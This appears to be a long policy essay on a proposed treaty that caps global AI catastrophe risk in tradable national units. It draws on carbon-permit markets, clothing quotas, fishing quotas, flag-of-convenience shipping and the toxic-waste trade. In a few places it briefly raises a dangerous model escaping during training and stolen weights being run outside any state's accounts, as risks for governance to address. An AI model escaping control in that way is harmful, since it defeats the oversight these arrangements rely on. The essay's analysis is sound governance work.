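Climate negotiators chose to count emissions where they occur, so if a factory in China makes goods for Americans, its emissions count as Chinese. Location is also easy to check for AI, because a large data centre uses a conspicuous amount of electricity. But a company can move a model after training it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer in under 15 minutes. If the company then ran the model in Texas, the United States would have to cover the risk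 from its use.

Registration is the easiest test to cheat, since a company can change it with paperwork. Counting the risk against the users' state would give importing countries a reason to be careful, but a dangerous model might escape during training, before it had any users. Brazil would then be answerable for a training run that its government had no power to stop.

A control test charges the risk to the state that governs the people who make the safety decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers as organisations, not to particular models or uses. The same reasoning supports charging the state that governs the developer. The test is harder to apply to joint ventures, such as one in which an Indian partner owns half of the project and can veto a release. It also removes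 the main reason to relocate, because the United States would still need 5 units for the run. India could lease it those units, but the run's location would still make no difference to the accounts.

International law does not settle whether to count risk by location or by the operator's nationality, because a state can claim authority both over what happens on its territory and over its own companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how far these claims overlap. About 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, and American companies operate about 48 per cent of the rest, measured by investment. The United States could therefore claim authority over 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48, or 76 per cent. If compute stood in for risk, counting by nationality instead of location would raise the American share by about 22 percentage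 points. This figure is rough because the paper could not identify the operator for 36 per cent of foreign investment and had little data on China.

Deficit states would probably prefer to count by location, which would let their companies use foreign shares while keeping control of the models. A surplus state with plenty of electricity might agree, but one with a weak power grid would do better under a control test, because foreign companies would have to lease its units wherever they built.

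### Clothing factories, fishing boats and ships

Companies have moved to use other countries' quotas before. From 1974 to 2004, rich countries limited clothing imports from individual exporting countries under the Multi-Fibre Arrangement and the agreement that replaced it. By the late 1970s these limits were holding back South Korean firms, while Bangladesh exported almost no clothing and faced no limits. In 1979 the South Korean company Daewoo took 130 employees of a new Bangladeshi firm, Desh, to its factory in Pusan for about six months of training. Within a decade, 115 of them had left Desh, many to start or manage competing factories. Bangladesh's clothing exports grew from almost nothing in 1980 to about $6.4 billion in 2005, roughly three-quarters of its total exports. The industry could survive without the quotas by the time they ended, since its exports almost doubled in the next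 five years.

The Maldives gained much less. Foreign firms had opened garment factories there to use its access to the American market, and closed them when the quotas expired.

Working conditions in Bangladesh's garment factories were often terrible. In 2013, when the minimum wage was about $38 a month, the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Quotas were only part of the reason factories were there, since low wages would have attracted buyers anyway. After the disaster, foreign clothing brands signed a binding agreement to pay for inspections of more than 1,600 factories, and many became safer.

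Firms also exploited the rules for deciding where a garment came from. Until 1996, American customs officials generally assigned a shirt to the country where workers cut the cloth. A Hong Kong company could cut the cloth at home, sew the shirts in mainland China and use Hong Kong's quota. Congress then changed the test to the place of assembly, so the same shirts counted as Chinese.

Spanish fishing companies did something similar from about 1980, registering boats in Britain and fishing from the British quota. The European Community divided its permitted catch among member states, largely according to past catches, and Spain's quotas were small. In 1988 Parliament responded by requiring most of the boats' owners to be British citizens living in Britain. The companies behind 95 boats sued, in the case known as *Factortame*. In 1991 the European Court of Justice ruled that the nationality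 rule violated their right to set up businesses in other member states, and the British government later paid about £55 million in compensation.

British ports gained little from boats that landed their fish in Spain, and British officials found it harder to check the catch there. In 1999 Britain started requiring boats that used its quota to land at least half of their catch in Britain, employ local crews or provide a comparable economic benefit. An AI treaty would need to give host states an explicit right to set similar conditions, or developers could challenge those conditions as the fishing companies did.

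A ship's country of registration sets most of the rules on board. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have only about 10 million people between them but register around 45 per cent of the world's merchant shipping capacity. The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define one. Companies based in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshallese registries. The host governments collect fees, but most of the ships' owners, crews and business are elsewhere.

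Lax flag states contributed to poor safety, and public anger grew after the Liberian-registered tanker *Amoco Cadiz* spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil off Brittany in 1978. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports. They now rate flags by how often inspectors detain the ships, and Liberia and the Marshall Islands have had good ratings for years. Other states were able to raise standards because ships have to enter their ports. States could similarly test AI models before allowing their use, but the tests would come too late if a model escaped during training.

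### Data centres in surplus states

Developers are already planning very large data centres outside the United States and China, but often in countries that would have small shares. The table's first column of figures comes from Europe 2031, which warns that such projects may not go ahead. To estimate how many units these projects would need, we assume that 50 units cover the 370 gigawatts of AI data centres that Europe 2031 expects worldwide in 2031. Each gigawatt then needs about 0.135 units, although a site that trained frontier models could need many more.

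| | Announced large sites (gigawatts) | Units needed a year | National share (units a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 5 | 0.7 | 9 |
| United Arab Emirates | 5 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Brazil | 2.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The Gulf states have money and energy but few people, so they would be deficit states. The UAE would need about ten times its share. India's share would cover around 67 gigawatts, but building there can be slow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the American company Colt started operating a 100-megawatt data centre in Mumbai six years after buying the land, while OpenAI powered up the first 147 megawatts of its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months.

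Africa would have as large a share as India but far less data-centre capacity and electricity with which to use it. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026), Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, and almost 600 million of its people lack electricity. Ethiopia's power stations can generate about 9,500 megawatts in total, while a single planned site in Texas would use 1,400. According to Yu's *The AI Race Beyond Chips* (2026), a $1 billion project in Kenya involving Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 has stalled over payment guarantees and its demand for power.

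Most countries could not host a large training run soon. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes a study that counted 225 clusters of cloud data centres. Only 132 had AI chips. These were in 33 countries, 24 of which had the equipment for training.

Hosting the chips also gives a government only limited control over them. Richardson and colleagues collected data on 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 56 per cent of the AI projects by value, and the researchers could confirm domestic operators for only 19 per cent. Every AI project for which they had chip information used American designs. Foreign control is not inevitable, since India and South Africa each had more than $10 billion of data-centre projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Yu warns that a host country may become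 "merely a landlord", and cites a separate study of 46 African AI projects worth $12.7 billion in which a few global companies kept control of the computing.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a host government can tax a data centre, inspect it and require its operator to work with local partners. It can also bargain harder once a company has spent billions on a building it can't move. But the government doesn't automatically control the models a company trains there, and a model left in the country will soon fall behind if its developer stops updating it.

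### AI leakage

Bornstein and Bedi use the term "AI leakage" for companies' relocation to avoid paying for compute allowances. Their free allowances are meant to prevent it. If states divided the global risk allowance in proportion to their computing, companies would have less reason to move, but most of the allowance would go back to the countries with the largest AI industries.

Under a global limit, the danger of a company relocating depends on where it goes. If it moves to a state outside the treaty, its risk no longer counts toward the limit. If it moves from the United States to India, the world stays within the limit, although total risk may rise if India would otherwise have left its units unused. The limit can also fail if the new regulator is less competent or more lenient. Suppose American assessors would correctly put a project's risk at 5 units, but Indian assessors put it at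 2. The treaty's accounts would then omit 3 units of risk, and India would have 3 more units to lease.

Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* argues that governments compete to offer lighter rules when companies can easily choose which government's rules apply to them. Its example is Delaware, which gets about a third of its revenue from business franchise taxes. A small state that depended on one AI company for much of its revenue would find it hard to shut down that company's training run. Companies' choices are limited, because they need investors and access to large markets, whose governments can impose conditions.

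### The American rule on remote access

The United States already tries to stop Chinese companies from getting around its limits on chip exports by renting chips in other countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, has been in force since 19 November. It requires exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. An exporter therefore needs a licence to supply a data centre in Malaysia if it knows that a Chinese company will rent enough of the chips.

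The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. One H100 chip is rated at about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Operators must add up the computing power of linked data centres, so a customer cannot stay below the threshold by spreading its work across them.

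The American government wrote the rule to protect its military and technological advantages, but a risk treaty could borrow its method. Negotiators could count a training run against the share of the state where the developer's ultimate parent company is based, and count linked sites together. A parent company's home is harder to change than a subsidiary's address, but it does not always show who is in control, since a foreign parent might own a company whose managers make every important decision themselves.

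The rule also restricts which developers some surplus states can attract. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, but companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Google could therefore equip a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian company could. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

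### Permission to leave and the security of models

The American government could probably stop frontier developers from leaving the country. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out that the president can tighten controls on chip exports and use emergency powers to block the movement of money and intellectual property, without asking Congress. A departing company would have to move or replace millions of chips, far more than the few thousand that smugglers often move at a time. It would also lose access to American banks and investors.

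In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, a reader objected that a company could move to Europe and keep using American data centres, and doubted that export controls cover model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The November rule supports that doubt, because BIS formally removed an export control category for weights that the Biden administration had created in 2025. But emergency powers might still cover weights, and Redwood Research notes that a company using American data centres would remain within the government's reach.

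Washington is most likely to permit the moves that give surplus states the least control, such as American-controlled projects abroad. Yu describes how the United States made it easier for the UAE government and approved Emirati companies to buy AI chips in July 2026, in connection with Emirati promises to invest in American AI infrastructure. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while supplying less powerful computing to other partners. Counting risk by location would give Washington another reason to permit American-controlled projects abroad, because each one in India would reduce the American deficit.

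Security is a legitimate reason for caution. Someone who stole a model's weights from an Indian data centre could run the model in a third country, and its risk would not appear in any state's accounts until somebody discovered the copy. A data centre can also be a military target, and Iran's armed forces have threatened OpenAI's planned site in the UAE. The developer could make theft harder by encrypting the weights and keeping the keys in California. But Indian inspectors could then test the model only if the company gave them access, so India would be lending its share to a project it could not check independently.

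### When the host should get the credit

A treaty could provide that a training run counts against the host's share only if the host has real authority over it. The host's regulators would need the power to test the model, stop the training and block the release, and the managers responsible for safety would have to answer to the host's courts. Otherwise, the state that controls the developer would have to cover the run, leasing units from the host if necessary. This would also protect the host's income, because a developer could not use the host's share in exchange for a few jobs and a vague promise of cooperation.

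Authority over a project would not by itself give the host the ability to build frontier AI. Daewoo's trainees learned how to run a clothing business and could take that knowledge to other firms. The AI equivalent would be Indian researchers learning to design training runs, rather than technicians learning to replace broken chips. A host that wants this ability should ask for research jobs and training as well as the facility.

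If the move succeeded, Indian researchers could leave to found their own company and add a competitor to the race, which makes a catastrophe more likely in Gan's model. A binding allowance would limit that effect, but only if India's regulators enforced it against a company that many Indians would see as a national champion. The new company would also use units that India had been leasing to others.

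India is the strongest candidate to host frontier AI development because it has a large share, many engineers and enough market power to bargain with developers. Ethiopia would also have a substantial share, about 0.8 units a year, but a large AI site could use a big part of the country's electricity. For the next decade, Ethiopia would probably gain more by leasing its units than by trying to host developers.

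## Retiring, reassigning or saving unused shares

A surplus state might neither lease its units nor host developers, perhaps because its government fears frontier AI, is holding out for a better price, or has not reached a decision. The effect on global risk would then depend on the treaty's rules for idle shares.

Suppose the ten-year phase-in is over and the limit is 50 units a year, each a 0.001 per cent risk of a global catastrophe. India has 9 units and its own companies use half of one, which leaves 8.5. If India retired the spare units, cancelling them permanently, developers worldwide would have 41.5 units between them, and the world's risk would be 17 per cent below the limit. If the treaty instead reassigned the units to states that wanted them, the risk would return to 50 units. If India banked them, the risk would be 41.5 units that year but could go well above 50 in a later year,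 when India used or sold its savings.

Retiring this year's units would leave India's claim to next year's intact, so a later government could change its mind.

### When holding back makes people safer

Retiring a unit reduces risk only if somebody would otherwise have used it, and the price is a good guide to whether they would. On the Effective Altruism Forum, del Villar points out that a pollution permit is worthless if no polluter plans to use it. Carbon permits in the EU cost about $0.10 in 2007, and permits in the American acid rain programme sold for $0.01 in 2025, so cancelling them would have achieved very little. If safer algorithms left developers with more AI units than they needed, India's units would also sell for very little, and retiring them would barely reduce risk.

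If the whole allowance is worth $4 trillion a decade, as assumed earlier, India would give up about $68 billion a year by retiring 8.5 units. Retiring them would prevent about 700,000 deaths a year on average, about 125,000 of them in India, if the catastrophe would kill everyone. India would bear the whole cost but receive 18 per cent of the benefit. Most governments would rather lease out their units and hope that others retired theirs.

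A country that holds back from using its units does not reduce global risk if other developers end up with them, which can happen without any official reassignment. In *Do carbon markets undermine private climate initiatives?*, Akey, Appel and colleagues (2024) studied companies in the EU carbon market that had promised to cut their emissions. The companies then used fewer permits but sold more, so total emissions may not have changed. Similarly, an Indian government could win praise for refusing to host frontier AI while leasing its units to companies in California.

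When Germany began closing coal power stations, the closures freed CO2 permits that companies elsewhere in Europe could have used. This problem is called the waterbed effect because pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany deletes EU CO2 allowances freed up by coal exit*, the government kept the permits for 2021 and 2022 off the market and gave up the money from selling them.

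Some negotiators might still prefer reassignment because, if states have agreed that 50 units is an acceptable risk, leaving 8.5 unused could needlessly delay medical discoveries. But a limit is the most risk that states will tolerate, and they may prefer less. Taking away idle shares could also encourage waste. Airlines have flown nearly empty planes to keep their airport slots, and a state might approve a dangerous project mainly to keep its share.

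### Saving risk for later

Suppose states allow a risk of 0.1 per cent a year for ten years. If developers use the allowance every year, the chance of no catastrophe is 0.999¹⁰, or 99.00 per cent. If they save all of it and create a 1 per cent risk in year ten, the chance is 99 per cent, which is the same to two decimal places.

Saving has an advantage, because a catastrophe would come about four and a half years later on average. A 1 per cent chance of living that much longer adds about 16 days to each person's life expectancy. But people might wait nine more years for whatever good the AI systems would do.

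The delay would also give researchers time to make AI safer. On Gan's figures, a year of safety research would cut a project's risk from 1 per cent to about 0.36 per cent. But if shares are measured in risk, a developer with 1 per cent saved up could then do almost three times as much work at the same total risk. Total risk would fall only if some of the saved allowance went unused.

Developers who wait also learn less, because they discover some problems only by running systems. Suppose assessors have underestimated the danger tenfold. If developers use their shares steadily, the true risk is 1 per cent a year, and near misses might expose the mistake after three years, at a total risk of about 3 per cent. If developers save everything for year ten, they might discover the mistake while already taking a 10 per cent risk, with more capable systems and several companies using their saved shares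 at once.

Letting countries save unused compute allowances is worse than letting them save unused risk allowances. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, as in the earlier example, a unit of compute saved in year one can do 512 times as much in year ten.

Countries probably cannot save up risks they did not take. A tonne of carbon that a country does not emit leaves room in the atmosphere for later emissions, but a year without dangerous AI leaves no room for extra risk later. At the start of year ten, people have survived either way, and they face a 1 per cent risk if developers saved their allowance or a 0.1 per cent risk if they did not. A state that saves its share holds only other states' promise to tolerate more danger later, including danger to children who were not born when governments made the promise.

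A country that saves its shares for nine years makes everyone safer during that time, and could fairly ask for something in return. Paying it money would reward that restraint without the danger of letting it use the saved shares later.

### Russia's and Ukraine's spare permits

Russia, Ukraine and much of Eastern Europe had a large surplus of Kyoto permits because their economies had shrunk since 1990, the base year for most targets. Critics called the surplus "hot air". Morel and Shishlov (2014), in *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*, put it at 2.22 billion tonnes a year. Without it, the combined target of the 36 countries that took part would have been 22.5 per cent below their starting emissions, instead of 4 per cent. The negotiators knew about the surplus and expected the United States to buy much of it.

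By the end of 2012, countries had more than 13 billion unused permits, each for one tonne. Kollmuss (2013), in *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained*, reports that Russia held 5.8 billion, Ukraine 2.6 billion and Poland 0.8 billion. Kyoto's rules let countries carry all their unused permits into the next period, from 2013 to 2020. This surplus would have let countries with targets avoid any further cuts until well after 2020.

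Governments meeting in Doha that December let countries keep the old permits but restricted their use:

- A country had to put its old permits in a separate reserve, and could use them only if its emissions exceeded its new allocation.
- It could buy old permits from other countries only up to 2 per cent of its own allocation for 2008 to 2012.
- Countries without a target for the new period, including Russia, could not sell old permits to countries that had one.

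Australia, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and two smaller countries also promised not to buy any.

Another Doha rule prevented new hot air. A country lost any part of its eight-year allocation that exceeded eight times its average yearly emissions from 2008 to 2010. Ukraine had proposed a target that would give it 706.5 million permits a year, though it had been emitting only 389.9 million tonnes a year, so it stood to lose about 2.5 billion permits. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan threatened to withdraw. In a footnote to the amendment, printed in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2013), Ukraine called its permits "legitimately acquired sovereign property".

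This rule would undo equal per-capita shares because it reduces each country's allocation to what the country has recently used. India would keep 0.5 units and lose 8.5. An AI treaty could borrow Doha's limits on old permits, but it would have to avoid cutting new shares.

The Doha agreement did not settle what would happen to the surplus after 2020. Carbon Market Watch's *Empty targets* (2019) counted 14.1 billion permits from the first period that were still available. The Government of Sweden's *Five EU Member States decide to cancel surplus of Kyoto Protocol units* (2015) puts the total that Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom promised to cancel at 634.9 million, less than 5 per cent of the surplus. The cancellations probably prevented few emissions, since there were far more permits than anyone needed. According to SBS's *Australia refuses to forfeit carryover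 credits in emissions accounting*, Australia declined to join them because it was relying on its spare permits to meet a later target.

To make sales of hot air more acceptable, some sellers set up Green Investment Schemes, in which they promised to spend the proceeds on cutting emissions. The Czech Republic sold permits to Japan and used the money to insulate homes. Ukraine also sold permits to Japan, but in 2010 prosecutors accused the previous government of spending the money on pensions, which the former prime minister denied. Where a scheme worked, the new cuts offset at least some of the emissions that the sale allowed. A state selling AI units could likewise spend the proceeds on safety research, though inspectors would struggle to show that the research removed as much risk as the sale permitted.

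### The European reserve

The EU's carbon market had its own surplus of more than 2 billion permits by 2013, about as many as it issued in a year, and the price fell to around €5. Since 2019 the EU has used a Market Stability Reserve to deal with it. Each year the European Commission counts the permits in circulation and adjusts the next auctions:

| Permits in circulation | What the Commission does |
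|---|---|
| More than 1,096 million | Moves 24 per cent of the number in circulation from auctions to the reserve |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Moves the amount above 833 million to the reserve |
| 400 to 833 million | Nothing |
| Less than 400 million | Auctions 100 million from the reserve |

Since 2023 the EU has also cancelled any permits in the reserve above 400 million. Carbon Market Watch's *Shooting blanks* (2026) reports that the EU cancelled 2.5 billion on 1 January 2023 and has cancelled more than 3.4 billion in total.

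This system can undo a private cancellation. When the cap was fixed, a charity that bought and cancelled a permit prevented a tonne of emissions, if someone would otherwise have used the permit. Perino (2018), in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed*, explains that the new rules make the long-run cap depend on what happens in the market. Cancelling one permit leaves one fewer in circulation. At the 24 per cent rate, the Commission then moves 0.24 fewer permits to the reserve, so companies can buy 0.24 more at auction. The remaining gap of 0.76 shrinks by another 24 per cent the next year, and after five years it is about 0.25. If the EU would have cancelled the permits in the reserve anyway, the charity has prevented only about a quarter of a tonne. TheCompensators, a group that bought and deleted permits, temporarily stopped in November 2017.

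A smaller transfer to the EU's reserve can now completely offset a private cancellation. In its *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026), the Commission counted 1,023 million permits, so it will move the 190 million above the 833 million threshold to the reserve. If someone had cancelled a million permits in 2025, the Commission would move exactly a million fewer. Emissions would be no lower if the EU was going to cancel that million itself. Private cancellations have been tiny anyway, at 739,044 permits since 2013 compared with 19.6 billion tonnes of emissions.

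Gerlagh and Heijmans (2019), in *Climate-conscious consumers and the buy, bank, burn program*, propose avoiding the problem by buying permits, holding them for years and only then cancelling them. Held permits still count as in circulation, so they do not reduce the number that the reserve takes in. According to *Manipulation of the carbon emissions system threatens climate targets* (2019), the same researchers calculated that national policies aimed at the long run may increase total emissions, because companies that expect to need fewer permits later save fewer now, and the EU then cancels fewer.

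Politicians can also change a cancellation rule. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed to stop cancelling permits and keep them as a buffer, which Carbon Market Watch warned could add up to 900 million tonnes of emissions. Governments and the European Parliament agreed in October to keep cancelling permits, but to raise the threshold above which reserve permits are cancelled from 400 million to 700 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). On the Commission's figures, the reserve should hold about 647 million permits at the end of 2026, so the EU would cancel none of them under the new threshold, compared with 247 million under the old one.

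### Choosing a rule for idle AI units

In the next table, India leaves its 8.5 spare units idle for ten years and uses or leases everything it has in year eleven. Developers elsewhere use all the units available to them every year.

| Rule | World risk in each of years 1–10 (units) | World risk in year 11 (units) | Total over 11 years (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle units expire each year | 41.5 | 50 | 465 |
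| Other states receive idle units | 50 | 50 | 550 |
| India can save without limit | 41.5 | 135 | 550 |
| India can save at most 8.5 units | 41.5 | 58.5 | 473.5 |
| The treaty body cancels 24 per cent of savings each year | 41.5 | 75.2 | 490.2 |

Expiry gives the lowest total risk and needs no decision from India, since doing nothing has the same effect as retiring the shares. Its main weakness is that sellers have to accept poor offers as the deadline approaches. Short periods also matter, because if shares were valid for a decade, developers could use them all in year ten even without banking.

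A limit on each state's savings helps less than the table suggests, because many states might use their savings at the same time. At the end of the phase-in, surplus states have 34 spare units between them. If each saved one year's spare units and they all used them in the same year, the world's risk that year would be 84 units. A ceiling on the world's total annual risk would prevent this.

Developers could also store the machines instead of the permits. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes the permits in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, as permission to build robots or compute. An expiry date on such permits would not stop a state from building its chips on time, leaving them switched off, and running them all years later.

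Paying states to retire their units would spare India the cost of making everyone safer. If India retired 8.5 units, the United States could expect about 30,000 fewer deaths a year from extinction risk. At the $13 million per life that American regulators use, this is worth about $390 billion, more than five times what India would give up. American developers would object because they want the same units. A payment fund would have to avoid buying units that nobody was going to use, and states might push for a larger global allowance so that they had more to sell.

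### A veto over frontier AI

If idle units expire or states can retire them, a large enough group of states could nearly stop frontier development. At the end of the phase-in, American developers create 36 units of risk a year, but the United States has a share of 2. If all the surplus states withheld their 34 spare units, the world's risk would fall to 16 units. If each frontier project creates 5 units, the United States could not run any, while China could still run one from its own share. The US government would probably see this as other countries giving China the lead.

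Such a group would be as hard to hold together as a sellers' cartel, because India alone could supply the 3 extra units that an American project would need. A partial reduction is more plausible. If India and the African states retired their 17.5 spare units, the world's risk would fall by 35 per cent and American developers would get about half of what they wanted.

Whether that power is objectionable depends partly on who uses it. India, Africa and the smaller surplus states have almost three-quarters of the world's people, and a halt with that much support would be easier to defend than one imposed by a single government. But some of those governments do not represent their citizens well, and patients everywhere could lose treatments that AI would have helped discover.

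The United States and other deficit states would know all this before signing, and could refuse to join or demand a larger allowance to make up for the units they expected to lose. If negotiators wanted developers to have 50 units and expected India to retire its spare ones, they could set the total at about 60. Retiring the spare units would then have no effect, much like a private cancellation in the EU market.

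A more open solution would be to limit how many units can go unused. The EU has a similar safeguard, which releases permits when fewer than 400 million are in circulation. If no more than 5 AI units a year could go unused, American developers could still get at least 31 of the 36 they wanted. The limit would have to cover units that expire as well as those that states deliberately retire, or governments could get around it by doing nothing. Once idle units exceeded the limit, the treaty body would have to lease out the excess and pay the owners, even those who had held units back because they thought the risk was too high.

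## Whether a state may sell its share of permitted risk

When India leases one unit to the United States, an American developer gains permission to create a 1 in 100,000 chance of a global catastrophe in a year, and India gives up permission to create the same amount of risk. Indians face the same danger from the American project as people in Peru or California do. A country that imports toxic waste, by contrast, takes money for a danger that falls mainly on its own people.

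Whether a sale adds any danger depends on what would otherwise have happened to the units. At the end of the phase-in, the world's limit is 50 units a year and India has 8.5 to spare. If a unit is equally dangerous wherever developers use it, there are three possibilities:

| What happens if India does not sell | World risk without the sale (units) | World risk with the sale (units) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
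| India uses the units at home | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| India retires the units or lets them expire | 41.5 | 50 | 8.5 |
| The buyer gets idle units from another state | 41.5 | 41.5 | 0 |

If India sells part of its share, total risk rises only if India would otherwise have left that part unused. The whole world would bear the increase. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, 82 per cent of the expected deaths would be outside India.

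A government that earns a lot from selling its units can seldom claim that the buyer would otherwise have bought them elsewhere. That claim is true only when sellers have more units than buyers want, and competition would then push the price close to zero unless a cartel or a price floor held it up. At the end of the phase-in the claim would be false, because American developers need 34 extra units and the surplus states have exactly 34 between them.

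### Indulgences

The medieval church sold indulgences, which were supposed to shorten a sinner's punishment after death. Goodin's *Selling Environmental Indulgences* (1994) compared them to charges for damaging nature, and Beder's *Market Based Solutions* (1996) summarises an earlier version of the argument. It holds that the church sold forgiveness only God could give, and that governments likewise sell permission to damage something they don't own. It also holds that payment makes the damage look respectable, whereas a fine marks it as wrong. Dirix et al. (2016) describe a related objection, that human life depends on the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon, so nobody should turn it into private property.

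Goodin also criticised the assumption that if nature can tolerate a few polluters, we should "make sure that all those slots are taken". This criticism fits AI risk well, because without trading or relocation the surplus states' 34 spare units would go unused and the world's risk would be 16 units instead of 50. But without relocation, a ban on sales would also cut American frontier development by about 94 per cent, so the United States would have little reason to sign a treaty containing such a ban.

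The philosopher Michael Sandel objected to emissions trading in *The New York Times* in December 1997, just after the Kyoto conference. He argued that rich countries should not be able to pay to avoid a duty to cut their own emissions, because this would weaken the stigma against polluting and the sense of shared sacrifice. *The Morality of Trading and Purchasing Pollution Emissions Rights* (1997) replied that trading was a responsible way to confront global warming. Sandel later conceded that emitting carbon dioxide is not wrong in itself, since everyone does it by breathing, and directed his criticism at excessive emissions. This reasoning is harder to apply to AI, because nobody has to create a risk of global catastrophe to live.

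However, if creating the risk is wrong, a developer with a free permit does wrong too, so the objection is to having a risk allowance at all, and a ban on sales would not answer it. Caney and Hepburn (2011), in *Carbon trading*, examined objections to carbon markets based on ethics, distributive justice and effectiveness. They concluded that only those about distributive justice succeed, and that these are reasons to reform the markets, not abolish them. Wilfred Beckerman and Joanna Pasek go further in *The Morality of Market Mechanisms to Control Pollution*, rejecting the claims that pollution is inherently immoral, that money cannot properly value the environment, and that selling permits unfairly favours the rich.

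These replies don't answer Sandel's worry about attitudes, which is about how a price changes people's behaviour. When day-care centres in Israel began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as a service they could buy. American officials who had paid for 34 units might similarly come to see AI risk as an expense. A treaty could reduce this danger by charging a price for risk within the limit and imposing real penalties, such as closing a project, for exceeding it.

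### The Swiss waste site

In 1993 Switzerland was looking for somewhere to store low- and medium-level nuclear waste. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in a village under consideration whether they would accept the site, then asked again with a yearly payment to each resident added to the offer. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) gives their results:

| People surveyed | Would accept without payment | Would accept with payment |
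|---|---|---|
| 305 | 50.8% | 24.6% |
| 206 | 41.0% | 27.4% |

In the larger survey, the number of supporters fell from about 155 to 75. In the smaller one, which covered other places that might have had to take the waste, support fell by a third. The size of the payment, which went as high as $8,700 per person, made no difference.

Economists say that a payment "crowds out" people's other reasons for doing something, such as a sense of civic duty, when it weakens them. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee also asked whether residents took the money as a sign that the site was dangerous, and found little support for that explanation. Payments don't always have this effect, since some studies have found that small rewards increase blood donations.

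People in a surplus state may have less goodwill for payment to erode. Swiss villagers could see the waste site as their contribution to solving a national problem, but few Indians are likely to feel a civic duty to let a Californian company endanger them. Payment might do more to weaken people's willingness to retire units. If Indian voters supported retiring units for the sake of humanity, an offer to pay India for each retired unit could turn a moral commitment into a commercial one, and the support might disappear when the payments stopped.

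The surveys show that a government can't assume its citizens would welcome a sale just because the price is good, but they don't show that a paid agreement is less valid than an unpaid one.

### The trade in toxic waste

In *The Lawrence Summers Memo*, Summers (1991), then the World Bank's chief economist, asked whether the bank should encourage more dirty industries to move to poor countries. One of the memo's arguments was that the health costs of pollution depend on the earnings people lose through illness and death, so pollution costs least where wages are lowest. By this measure, losing 30 years of work costs $1.8 million where people earn $60,000 a year, but $30,000 where they earn $1,000.

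The memo caused an outcry after it leaked. Lant Pritchett, the economist who drafted it, said in Harvard Magazine's *Toxic Memo* (2001) that the passage was an ironic aside in a seven-page critique of a draft bank report, and that someone had circulated it without that context. Summers took responsibility for signing the memo and called its basic sentiment "obviously all wrong".

Trading AI units could not shift the danger of extinction onto people with low wages. If an American company buys Malawi's units, Malawians are no more likely to die than Americans are. Low wages could still affect the price, because a poor government may accept an offer that a rich one would refuse.

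Governments had already begun to regulate the waste trade. In 1988 Nigerians discovered that Italian businessmen had left thousands of drums of toxic waste on land rented for about $100 a month in the small port of Koko. The following year governments adopted the Basel Convention, under which an exporting state must send detailed information to every state that a shipment would enter or cross. The shipment may go ahead only if all of them consent in writing, according to SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment agency. A state can also ban imports of hazardous waste, and the treaty text reproduced by Global Health Rights then requires other members to prevent exports to it.

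Many governments decided that consent was not enough. In 1995 they adopted an amendment that bars Liechtenstein and the members of the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from exporting hazardous waste to the rest of the world. Agence Europe's *Ban on shipment of hazardous waste from rich to poor countries* (2019) reports that it took effect only in December 2019, after 97 countries had ratified it. The United States, Japan, Russia, India and Brazil had not. InforMEA, a UN database of environmental treaties, now lists 104 parties to the amendment, little more than half of the convention's membership.

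The main reason for the ban does not apply to AI units. Waste is more dangerous in a country without the equipment to treat it, but Malawi's lack of AI inspectors does not make a unit it sells more dangerous if the buyer's country has good inspectors. The consent rule would be harder to adapt. A waste shipment concerns the few states on its route, but an AI project that could cause human extinction concerns every state. If each sale needed the written consent of all states concerned, any government could block it. An import ban could not keep the danger out either. States would therefore have to consent to the global limit when they signed the treaty, instead of approving each sale.

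### Poor sellers

Resources' *One Economist's Thoughts about Moral Concerns over Cap and Trade* describes the objection that a voluntary trade can be unfair if one side starts out much worse off. One of its examples is a poor farmer who agrees to sell a kidney to a rich person, but who might never have considered it if he or she had enough money for food and rent.

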